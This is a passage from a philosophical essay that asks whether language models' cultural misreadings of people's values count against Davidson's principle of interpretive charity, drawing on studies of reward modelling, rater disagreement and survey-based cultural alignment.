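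The networks' assumption is narrower than Davidson's charity because it concerns only how well the agents pursue their goals, not whether the goals are good. The two assumptions can support opposite conclusions about the woman. If she acts sensibly on what she wants, her staying suggests that she wanted to stay. But if she wants what an individualist interpreter thinks worth wanting, she probably wanted the job. The charge of projection applies most directly to the second assumption, although an interpreter who uses only the first must still decide what would count as a mistake.

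### Whose standard of error

Armstrong and Mindermann write that dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes reveals "the cultural background of the decomposer". They cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Gabriel (2020) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that when a system learns morality from human examples, someone has to choose whose behaviour it learns from and whether to exclude anyone as unethical or unreasonable, and that the people it learns from may themselves be mistaken.

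A language model's standard of error comes from its training, and developers don't usually write it down. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, measured part of this standard in models from 2024. They asked the models to reason step by step and predict which of two gambles people would choose. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choice that pays more on average, while people's choices correlated with it at only 0.48, so GPT-4o predicted far more rational choices than people made.

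In another task, models judged which of two choices among sweets showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though their own choices often aren't rational. Human judges may therefore approve of a model's reading because they share its mistaken assumption.

Examples about gambles and sweets can't show whose idea of family duty a model relies on. Assuming that people act rationally would favour the duty account, because the woman did stay. But a model trained on many texts that describe family obligation as a burden may interpret her staying as a mistake caused by her parents. Researchers could check this with a second story, in which a woman leaves her parents for a job after her friends and teachers urge her to go. If the model's answers cite pressure only when the woman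 stays, its standard for what counts as a mistake favours leaving.

### Richer evidence, reasons and corrections

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair, because a few modest assumptions may be enough to infer the rest. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) supports this, finding that under certain conditions, small errors about how people make decisions cause only small errors about what they want. An interpreter may therefore not need a perfect theory of family pressure, but mistaking a sincere conviction for obedience is not a small error.

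Evidence about how a person makes mistakes can also help. Shah and colleagues taught a network how agents planned by giving it 7,000 examples that included what the agents wanted. It then earned 89.5% on cases where it didn't know what they wanted. An interpreter could similarly check whether the woman gives in when her parents oppose something she clearly wants, such as seeing a doctor. If she stands up to them easily, pressure becomes a weaker explanation for her staying. But people may resist pressure over a doctor's appointment and still give in over a career. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

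Seeing more of a person's choices doesn't guarantee that a language model will infer their preferences better. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) found that a model reliably learned a decision maker's preferences in some regions of the problems studied but persistently failed in others.

Knowing how someone reached a decision can show what they wanted when their actions alone don't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are good enough. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. She would call in either case, though her goals would be opposite. The obvious way to find out which is true is to ask her what she was thinking.

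*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) shows how much a stated reason can change the reading of a preference. A user told a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and a rater compared two replies that both asked for clarification. The rater preferred the longer one, explaining that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive, particularly in asking the user to rephrase "in English". Without that explanation, an interpreter might conclude that the rater likes detail.

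Asking people has limits too. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. And if the woman says she wanted to stay, an interpreter who thinks a pressured daughter would say the same learns nothing from her answer. Letting her correct the reading helps only if her correction can change how likely the interpreter thinks that reading is. To avoid explaining her correction away, the interpreter could decide in advance what she would have to say, and in what circumstances, to show that the career account is wrong.

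### Two senses of agreement

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common view that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and a system serving many should satisfy their combined preferences. A procedure that reduces many people's answers to one assumes, or creates, agreement among them. Charity doesn't address whether those people agree with each other, because it only asks the interpreter to look for agreement with the people they interpret.

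An interpreter can misjudge how divided a group is without projecting their own values onto it, or the reverse. An individualist who doesn't value family duty might correctly see that most people in a town do, but wrongly assume that everyone there does. Another interpreter might know that the town is divided but project by overestimating how many people share their own view.

Developers combine people's answers when they train a reward model to score replies. Many use the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula:

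P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Suppose one reply advises the woman to take the job and another advises her to stay, and 70% of raters prefer the first. The formula fits this with a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It would give the same gap if every rater mildly favoured the first reply and chose it 70% of the time. Because the formula assumes that all raters share one set of scores and choose somewhat inconsistently, it treats the convictions of the other 30% as noise.

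The next stage of training can make this worse. A chat model that always gives the higher-scoring reply will advise every such woman to take the job, even if only 70% of raters preferred that advice. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, so the real effect may be smaller.

Many developers remove the split even earlier, by recording only the majority's choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual ratings in two datasets and found that raters disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Even when trained on every individual rating, reward models favoured one reply about as strongly in these cases as when raters agreed. Most of the disagreements were about matters such as length, formatting or unclear requests, so these figures don't measure moral division. But raters also disagreed about safety and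 about when and how a model should refuse.

### What the winning reply depends on

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often.

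This favours the majority's choice when there are only two replies, but it may not when there are more. Suppose the raters also see a curt reply and a rambling one, both advising the woman to stay. The 70% rank these below the better-written advice to stay, but the other 30% prefer any advice to stay over advice to leave.

| Reply | Ranking by 70% of raters | Ranking by 30% of raters | Average share of wins |
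|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 1st | 4th | 70% |
| Stay, well written | 2nd | 1st | 77% |
| Stay, curt | 3rd | 2nd | 43% |
| Stay, rambling | 4th | 3rd | 10% |

Once two poor replies are added, the well-written advice to stay overtakes the advice to leave for the highest score, although 70% of raters prefer the advice to leave in every direct comparison. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise notes that Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one head-to-head, and argues that no method of training on preferences is neutral about values.

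Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10, mentioning it adds 1.2 points per customer on average. But 80% of customers would rate a reply higher without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to identify the reply with the highest average benefit. But giving more weight to strong feelings could let a few extreme people decide for everyone.

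The choice of raters can matter as much as the method. Suppose 90% of people in one country and 20% in another prefer the advice to take the job over the advice to stay. If 60% of the raters come from the first country, 62% of all raters will prefer the advice to take the job. If only 40% come from there, the figure falls to 48% and most raters prefer the advice to stay, even though preferences within each country haven't changed.

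Written principles don't remove this dependence. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, discusses a finding by Buyl and colleagues that in many comparisons the stated principles conflict or don't favour either reply. Raters must then use their own judgement, and the final label doesn't show that they did.

Recruiting raters from more countries helps, but it may not be enough. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, but all of them spoke English, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

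Even a perfectly representative group of raters can't express a preference for a kind of reply they never see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the replies on offer are secular, a religious rater's choice among them can't show that they would have preferred a religious one.

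This problem is common in practice. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average across 21 models. Asking a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, so the models could evidently write such replies but rarely did by default.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested this on a mix of human ratings, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, without labeling which was which. In one version, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness ratings, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness ratings. This fell to 53% for the combined ratings, correctly indicating that the data lacked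 important information.

In the woman's case, though, a wide range of scores could mean that raters disagree about family duty or that they were careless. Kirk and colleagues linked each rating to an anonymous rater's profile, so researchers can check whether the same people consistently take the same side. Without such records, the model can adopt the majority's view as its own answer, and may then start by assuming that people whom nobody asked share it.

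## What corrects a skewed reading, and what correction costs

A model that starts from a wrong assumption about a group needs better evidence about that group. Users can include this evidence in their questions, and developers can add it through further training. Most of these remedies make readings more accurate on average but make some worse.

### Naming the country

The simplest remedy is to name the country in the prompt, which should make the model use what it has learned about that country instead of its default answer. Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), using five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. The models answered the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, first as "an average human being" and then as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories.

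When the prompt named no country, all five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to the survey results for 71% of countries, GPT-4's for 78% and GPT-4 Turbo's for 81%. GPT-4o's average distance from each country's correct position on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57.

For the other countries, the prompt didn't help or made the results worse. The table shows GPT-4o's greatest success among the examples Tao and colleagues give, then its five worst failures.

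| Country or territory | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |

Projection can't explain the failures. It would leave the answer for Finland between the model's default position and Finland's real one, which were only 0.20 apart, but naming Finland moved the answer by at least 2.23. The model may have exaggerated something it associates with Finns, although a distance doesn't show the direction of the error. For Jordan, projection can account for an error of at most 0.36 out of 4.10, a weight of about 0.09.

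The default prompt asked about an average human being, so the answers may not have been GPT-4o's own views. The country prompts asked for role-play rather than a forecast. Some newer models, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, still make the opposite error and shift their answers too little.

### Which countries models read best

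Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared several remedies across 59 countries. They divided World Values Survey respondents into 2,420 subgroups, each defined by a country and two other traits, such as women aged 18 to 24 in Ethiopia. Nine models with downloadable weights, mostly from 2023 and 2024, answered 160 questions as a member of each subgroup. For each question,

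accuracy = 1 − JSD

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's spread of answers and the subgroup's. A score of 1 means that the two are identical. The researchers combined these scores into one for each country.

The models' average accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. Each model's accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.14 between its best and worst countries. Accuracy was higher for Australia, North America and Europe, and lower for Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, it rose with national income, internet use, quality of government and individualism. These tend to go together, so the correlations don't show which matters. Countries whose people disagree more weren't consistently harder to predict.

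Jian and colleagues examined Iraq more closely with GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models. On more than half the questions, its answers for Iraqis were closer to Americans' actual answers than to Iraqis' own. This looks like a pull toward American values, but their main example doesn't quite fit that explanation. Over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans trust their family completely, while the model estimated about 40% for both. Since that is too low even for Americans, the model seems to have used a default of its own that happens to be nearer the American figure.

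### When average accuracy rises but inequality doesn't fall

Average accuracy can rise even if only a few countries gain, but inequality falls only if the lowest-scoring countries gain more than the rest. Suppose a model scores 0.50 for one country and 0.70 for another. If a remedy raises the second score to 0.80, the average rises from 0.60 to 0.65 and the gap widens from 0.20 to 0.30.

Jian and colleagues mainly measure inequality with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the country scores divided by their average. If both countries in the example gain 0.10, the gap between them stays the same, but the coefficient falls because the average is higher. The table therefore shows both measures for two of the models.

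| Model and remedy | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst country | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B, description only | 0.739 | 0.140 | 0.049 |
| GLM-4-9B, with related answers | 0.768 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, description only | 0.539 | 0.102 | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with related answers | 0.608 | 0.118 | 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with answers found through its own ideas | 0.573 | 0.149 | 0.072 |
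| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on human preferences | 0.514 | 0.155 | 0.064 |

The "related answers" are survey results from the same subgroup. For example, before asking how important family is, the researchers might tell the model how likely people in the subgroup are to call friends, religion and work very important, so that the model has to guess less. In these two rows of the table, a simple search chose the three survey questions that shared the most distinctive words with the target question.

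Adding this kind of information was the most reliable remedy. It improved accuracy and equality for most models, though the older Llama 2 became less accurate. It also worked on a second survey covering 20 countries, where the word search raised the models' average accuracy from 0.598 to 0.648.

In another version, the model first generated text about the question, and the search used that text to find related answers. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy but made it much more unequal. When the model predicted how far Mexicans trust people of other nationalities, the simple search brought its answer closer to the survey, but the search based on its own text moved the answer back toward its original guess. An interpreter who thinks the woman gave in to pressure might similarly ask only about pressure.

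### Local languages and preference training

Jian and colleagues also tested prompts in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. These usually improved accuracy for countries where those languages are spoken, but Llama 3 models did worse in Arabic and a small Qwen model did worse in Spanish. The gains were fairly balanced across languages for four of the eight models, but for the other four they were concentrated in particular language groups, which skewed those models toward a new set of countries.

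Changing the prompt language can reverse a model's answer to a single question. In the survey, 90% of Jordanians would choose security over freedom, while 70% of Americans would choose freedom. When Qwen2.5-72B answered as Jordanians in English, it put all its probability on freedom, but in Arabic it put 79.2% on security. More training on Arabic text didn't reliably improve accuracy for Jordan, however. When Jian and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 with and without such training, accuracy with the training was 3.4% higher for Morocco but 1.2% lower for Jordan.

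Preference training, the stage that uses ratings, brought no systematic improvement. Three of the models that Jian and colleagues trained this way, one from Mistral and two from Alibaba, also appear in their main comparison. All twelve retrained versions of these models were less accurate than the originals, and ten had a higher coefficient of variation. This isn't surprising, because the ratings were about whether replies were helpful and harmless, so they contain little information about what Iraqis value. Training on ratings by people reduced accuracy less than training on ratings by GPT.

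### Training on survey answers

Developers can also train a model directly on the survey answers of people it reads badly. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried this with Bielik, a Polish model, and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3. They asked each model to answer as 63 types of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, rating how important God is in that person's life from 1 to 10. They then trained each model on the five types it had read worst, using each type's most common answers to questions unrelated to religion.

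The five types of people Bielik read least accurately were all American. After training on 1,180 examples, its average error for these types, measured by Wasserstein distance, fell by 16.8%. Its error also fell by 10.4% for Slovaks, but rose by 50.2% for Chinese people. The five types it read least accurately were now all older Chinese people. The average change across all 58 types not included in the training was small and not statistically significant, which hid the increase in error for Chinese people.

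Czolgowski and Iyasele think Bielik learned something about Americans that carried over to religion. A simpler explanation is that it learned to give higher numbers. Before training, it answered 5 about 90% of the time for one of the American types, while the American average is 6.7. Higher answers would bring it closer to Americans and to Slovaks, whose average is 6.4, and further from the Chinese average of 2.8. A better test of whether it learned about Americans would use a question on which Americans score below the model's usual answer.

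The training made Qwen3 less accurate. Its five worst types were all Chinese, and its error for them rose by 13.9% on average, although this change wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Its error for other Chinese people rose by 27.6%. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest several possible causes, including that Qwen3 was too small to learn from the examples.

### Personas built from values

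*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* leaves the model unchanged and gives it descriptions of individual people. The researchers turned each of a real respondent's answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into a sentence about that person's values. The model then answered 35 other World Values Survey questions as each person, and the researchers averaged the answers by country.

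The study tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, on ten countries. In most combinations of model and country, prompts that described a person's values worked better than prompts that gave only a country or the person's demographic traits. The gains were largest for countries that models usually read badly, such as Ghana. When a prompt already described someone's values, adding their nationality made only a modest difference.

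The wording of the descriptions mattered because models infer too much from a single opinion. A model told that someone opposed homosexuality, for instance, might assume that the person was conservative about everything. Sentences written to discourage such inferences produced more accurate predictions. The benefit of the value questions also varied by place. A measure of whether people put freedom and participation above order and prices improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

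The models' answers still varied less than people's, so the researchers added a calibration step. If p is the model's probability for an option and r is the option's number on the scale, the new probability is proportional to

p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

Raising T above 1 spreads the answers out, and β then restores the original average. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 4%, 32% and 64% to options 1, 2 and 3 on a scale, for an average of 2.60. Setting T to 2 changes them to about 13%, 36% and 51%, which lowers the average to 2.38. Adding the right β gives about 6%, 28% and 66%, which returns the average to 2.60 with slightly more spread than at first. In the study, calibration brought the variety of answers much closer to that of real people without changing the predicted averages.

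It's unclear how well these methods would work outside the surveys used to develop them. The value personas predicted answers to questions that weren't used to build them, but those questions came from the same survey. If people in one country tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, that habit will affect both the personas and the answers they are supposed to predict. The related answers that Jian and colleagues supplied as clues have the same problem, even in their second survey, because the clues and the target questions came from the same survey each time. The fine-tuning study tested only one question. None of the three studies tested its method on conversations or on people's behavior.

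These methods also need survey data from the people in question, or from people like them, so they can't help much with a population nobody has surveyed. For one person, the nearest equivalent is to ask a few questions before guessing the rest. An interpreter could ask the woman who stayed with her parents about authority, religion and family before deciding why she stayed. But the persona study shows better predictions for countries, and warns that this doesn't imply accurate predictions for individuals.

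### Human rights and less Western models

Some researchers worry that making models less Western could also weaken their support for human rights. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) asked five older models for their own answers to World Values Survey questions. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters.

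In the table, "Western lean" is the correlation between how closely a model's answers match those of a country and whether that country is Western. The other columns show the percentage of answers judged to violate each document.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
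| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. That holds for the Universal Declaration compared with GPT-4. But Qwen's rate is almost the same as that of GPT-3.5, the most Western model, and BLOOM's is lower than GPT-3.5's under all three regional charters. GPT-4 did best under every document, perhaps because it was more capable or because OpenAI trained it more carefully. Five models are too few to separate these explanations from a Western lean.

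The judgements are also uncertain. They matched human labels for 91% of a random sample of 150 answers, but only about 14% of all answers counted as violations of the Universal Declaration. If the true rate is similar, a judge that never found a violation would be right about 86% of the time.

At least one of the violations is a factual claim, not a moral view. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in "this country's elections", without being told which country was meant. The judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although reporting an abuse isn't the same as approving of it. Other examples are more worrying. BLOOM and Llama 3 agreed that a man who can't father children isn't a real man, and BLOOM and GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

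### How much of the lean to keep

The best argument for keeping some of the skew is that local opinion sometimes tolerates serious harm. In the survey data that Zhou and colleagues cite, 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan said a man is never justified in beating his wife. GPT-3.5's own answer was "never justified". A model whose own answers matched opinion in each country would stop giving that answer to users in Tajikistan, including women whose husbands beat them.

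Critics can reply that this again makes one culture the judge of the others. Appealing to human rights only partly answers them. The Universal Declaration isn't simply a Western document, since African, Asian and Latin American states were among those that supported it in 1948, but someone still has to interpret it. The two researchers who labelled answers by hand disagreed about 12% of them, including whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights. If developers or models that lean towards Western values make such decisions, those values may influence what counts as a right.

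Human rights also justify much less than the whole skew. They give a model good reason to condemn wife-beating, but no obvious reason to favour putting a career before ageing parents. Article 29 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives individuals a duty to support parents in need. A developer could therefore keep the model's views on violence and equality while making it less individualist about family duty.

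Another reply is that a model can report a value accurately without endorsing it. This works well for forecasts. A model can predict that many people in Tajikistan will say wife-beating is sometimes justified and still condemn the practice when asked for its own view. It also works for translation. If a speaker says that it is right to refuse a job abroad for one's parents, the translator should write "right", even if the translator disagrees. Softening it to "respectful" would hide what the speaker values.

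In these cases, correcting the reading needn't weaken a model's support for human rights, because the models that Zhou and colleagues tested were giving their own answers. A country prompt or a set of survey answers affects only the conversation that contains it, but further training changes the model for everyone and may change its own answers along with its readings. Researchers who train a model to read Tajik opinion better should also check whether it still condemns wife-beating.

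Models may also fail to separate their own answers from their readings of other people. More than half of Chinese respondents gave God the lowest possible importance rating, but Qwen3 usually answered 7 or 8 for them. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that raters had treated low answers as disrespectful during post-training. They didn't test an earlier version of the model, so this is a guess. If they are right, training meant to make the model's own answers polite also made it misread other people.

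Advice is harder, because a model can't advise someone without treating some considerations as more important than others. If the woman asks whether to take the job, an accurate account of opinion in her country doesn't settle what she should do. The model could find out what she values and advise her on that basis, which would avoid imposing its own view or her neighbours'. But suppose another woman says her husband was right to hit her. A model that relied only on her stated values would have to agree. It could tell her he was wrong only if it had a moral view that didn't depend on hers.

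## Whether the findings count against interpretive charity

Critics of charity can use the findings about language models to argue that broad agreement doesn't protect an interpreter from ethnocentric error. A model agrees with almost everyone about how parents, jobs and promises ordinarily work, and it interprets people fluently, yet it still misreads some people's values as closer to its own culture's than they are. The critics can add that a rule telling interpreters to seek agreement would entrench this error.

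The evidence for projection is mixed. Projection could explain why models underestimated how much people care about purity and why one model often placed Iraqis too close to Americans, but so could ignorance. Projection can't explain GPT-4o's errors about Finland. Still, the critics only need some errors to come from projection, and those about purity and sexual morality may. It is harder to tell whether charity has anything to do with those errors.

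### Whether a language model follows charity

A model trained on text prediction is scored on how well it predicts what people say, whether or not its own answers would match theirs. To predict how a Nigerian father will finish a sentence about what his son owes him, the model needs to have learned what such fathers say. If it misreads Nigerians, the reason may simply be that its training data included too little of their writing.

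GPT-4o expected people to choose more rationally than they do, and another model read people's personalities too favourably. These findings look like charity, but Davidson's principle isn't a habit of thinking well of people.

Research on animal communication offers a closer match. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether a computer could translate whale sounds without a dictionary or any translated examples. The computer has a collection of texts in the unknown language and a "prior", which measures how plausible any English sentence is. It compares many ways of translating the collection and picks the one whose translations are most plausible overall. This is very close to charity, because it interprets the speakers as saying what the interpreter would expect.

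Their example uses Welsh sentences about which sea creatures eat which. The word *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks eat sharks" is the only English sentence that repeats an animal, so *siarc* probably means "shark". *Eog* appears in a sentence with *siarc*, so it probably means "salmon".

For languages that describe a network of facts like this, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the share of mistranslated sentences is very likely to stay below a constant multiple of

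log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

In this formula, n is the number of things in the English network, r is the number in the unknown language's network, d is the average number of links per thing, and m is the number of texts. The common ground, α, runs from 0 (the networks are unrelated) to 1 (they agree completely). More texts shrink the second term toward zero but leave the first unchanged. If α halves, d must quadruple to keep the first term the same. The formula suggests why an interpreter with plenty of text can remain wrong, though it is only an upper limit, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't present their model as an accurate picture of natural language.

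In an invented example, speakers of an unknown language say that *mora* owe care to *teli*. The interpreter finds "parents owe care to children" more plausible than the reverse, and so takes *mora* to mean "parents" and *teli* to mean "children". The speakers actually mean that children owe care to their parents, so charity has led the interpreter to reverse their view. But the speakers also say that *teli* give birth to *mora* and are older than them. Under the mistaken translation, children would be older than their parents and give birth to them. One unfamiliar moral claim is much easier to accept than several absurd ones, so the interpreter swaps the two words and discovers the disagreement.

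This supports Davidson, since agreement about birth and age reveals the moral difference. But it can do so only because words like "parent" have so many non-moral uses. A word like *talu* appears mostly in moral judgements, so facts about birth and age can't settle whether it means "right" or "respectful".

### Triangulation

In his later work, Davidson requires more of an interpreter than charity. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, uses the example of watching television to explain the problem. What a viewer says has many causes, including the light in front of the screen, the signal in the cable and the distant event on the news. Something has to determine which of these the viewer is talking about. Davidson's answer is triangulation, in which two people respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. They are talking about whatever lies where the two causal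 chains meet.

Claudine Verheggen, developing Davidson's account, holds that two lions can respond to the same gazelle and to each other without having thoughts about gazelles. To have such thoughts, they would also need to communicate in language and understand that they could be wrong. A shared view of the world then helps speakers tell mistakes from differences in meaning, as in Davidson's example of the ketch and the yawl. If a friend calls a hedgehog a "rabbit" because he can't see its head, you can work out why he went wrong because you can see the animal too.

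Davidson applied similar ideas to computers in *Turing's Test*. A judge who exchanges typed messages with a computer can't tell whether it means anything by its words, because the judge can't see what in the world those words respond to. The computer also needs the right history to mean something by a word. If it has never had contact with dogs, it doesn't mean dog by "dog", even if it uses the word correctly.

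Several philosophers have applied this account to language models. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, concludes that the models still fail Davidson's test, because thought is social and communicative. Astapova-Viazmina (2026), in *Тріангуляція Девідсона та штучний інтелект*, by contrast, describes AI's change from a tool into an autonomous mediator.

Post-training might bring a model closer to what Davidson requires. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an argument by Mollo and Millière that human ratings give a text-trained model a standard outside the text, which could connect its words to the world. If this works for values too, the raters act as the second person in Davidson's triangle. The model would then learn what counts as a mistake from the raters, not from the woman whose values it is reading.

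If a language model isn't an interpreter in Davidson's sense, its errors can't refute his account of interpretation, but his defenders can't count its fluency as a success for charity either. Critics can reply that people wrote the text the model learned from. A model that learned about Morocco from English-speaking journalists and travellers may repeat their misreadings, and those writers did share a world with Moroccans, so the model would be evidence about human interpreters. Even so, its errors wouldn't show whether the writers had assumed too much agreement or too little, as Darwin did in Patagonia.

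Triangulation is disputed. Ludwig isn't convinced that adding a second person settles what anyone's thoughts are about, or that people need language to understand error. Someone alone could discover a mistake in a calculation because relying on it caused trouble. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, responds to Ludwig's doubts about whether the argument shows that language and thought are social. If Ludwig is right, the lack of a shared conversation about the world is a weaker reason to disqualify a language model as an interpreter.

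### Interpreting the model itself

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies radical interpretation to how people can interpret machines, rather than how machines interpret people. Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour and Lewis's from all the physical facts. Chalmers adds an interpreter who works from computational facts, such as a network's connections and activity, to find out what the system represents as true and what its goals are. He allows broader notions than belief and desire, so the project doesn't depend on whether a model has a mind.

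Testing for projection requires knowing the model's own view, but its answers to survey questions are often unstable. Chalmers discusses an experiment that instead examined activity inside a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers trained a probe, a simple program that reads information from a network's activity, to detect whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activity from the "black" pattern to the "white" one, the network's moves changed to suit a white piece.

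A similar experiment could look for the activity that corresponds to a model's own acceptance of family duty, change it, and see whether the model reads the woman differently. The researchers would have to make sure the activity reflected acceptance, because a model can represent the sentence "adult children must care for their parents" without accepting it, for example when it predicts what someone else will say. Chalmers similarly points out that a system that represents a group being denied loans might believe this is happening or be trying to bring it about.

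### Shared background and contested values

Defenders of charity can repeat Dresner's reply that the agreement it requires is mostly about mundane things, not survey answers on divorce or obedience. In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson points out that a computer can store a flight's departure time without knowing that the flight leaves on Tuesday, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Beliefs about family duty also depend on many others, such as what parents are and how people age. An error of half a point on a five-point scale is tiny compared with all this agreement.

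The reply is convincing about ordinary beliefs, but Davidson also says that interpreters rely on their own views of "what is valuable in itself" when they work out what other people want. A defender who limits charity to the background has to say which values belong to that background. Lillehammer's small core of shared values would be a reasonable choice, though choosing it means giving up Davidson's claim that well-informed people would agree on more.

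A second defence is that nobody can find an error in one interpretation without trusting another. Researchers who say that a model misjudges Moroccans have accepted a translated questionnaire and assumed that Moroccans understood it, so their findings can't show that interpretation always fails. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* draws on Davidson in a related way to reject the idea that language models create worlds of their own, detached from shared human experience. But the charge of projection doesn't require either claim. A model's reading can be ethnocentric even if a survey corrects it, and the correction here came from asking Moroccans, not from assuming that they agreed with the interpreter.

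Defenders can also argue that a bias isn't built into interpretation if more evidence removes it. Adding survey answers from the same group made most models more accurate. But evidence helps less when an interpreter also uses an assumption to decide what the evidence means, like the interpreter who attributed even the woman's private refusal to her upbringing.

Suppose people in a country rate their agreement with family duty at 4.2 out of 5 on average, and two interpreters would each rate their own at 2.0. The first interpreter hears every answer correctly but counts their own opinion as ten additional answers. The second does the same, but also hears each answer as a fifth of the way closer to their own view, perhaps by attributing some of the agreement to politeness or pressure. The table shows what each would conclude.

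| People asked | Hears answers correctly | Hears answers as closer to their own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.10 | 2.88 |
| 90 | 3.98 | 3.58 |
| 990 | 4.18 | 3.74 |

The first interpreter gets steadily closer to 4.2, but the second can never get past 3.76, however many people they ask. In radical interpretation, the interpreter begins without knowing what any of the answers mean, so they have to use charity both to make the starting guess and to help decide what the evidence means.

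This gives critics their best answer to the point about shared background. That background includes assumptions about what counts as pressure, politeness or harm, and a skew in them is hard to see because it affects how the interpreter understands every correction. Davidson treats an inexplicable disagreement as a sign of bad interpretation, but he has no matching warning for agreement that comes too easily. An interpreter who translates *talu* as "respectful" sees no disagreement to explain, and so has no reason to recheck the translation. Interpreters could check agreements too without giving up the principle of charity. If they don't, critics are right that seeking agreement can hide a mistake.

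### What a realist, a relativist and a defender of humanity would say

A moral realist thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. A realist might welcome a model whose own answers lean toward one morality, if that morality is correct, but its correctness wouldn't excuse misreading people who reject it.

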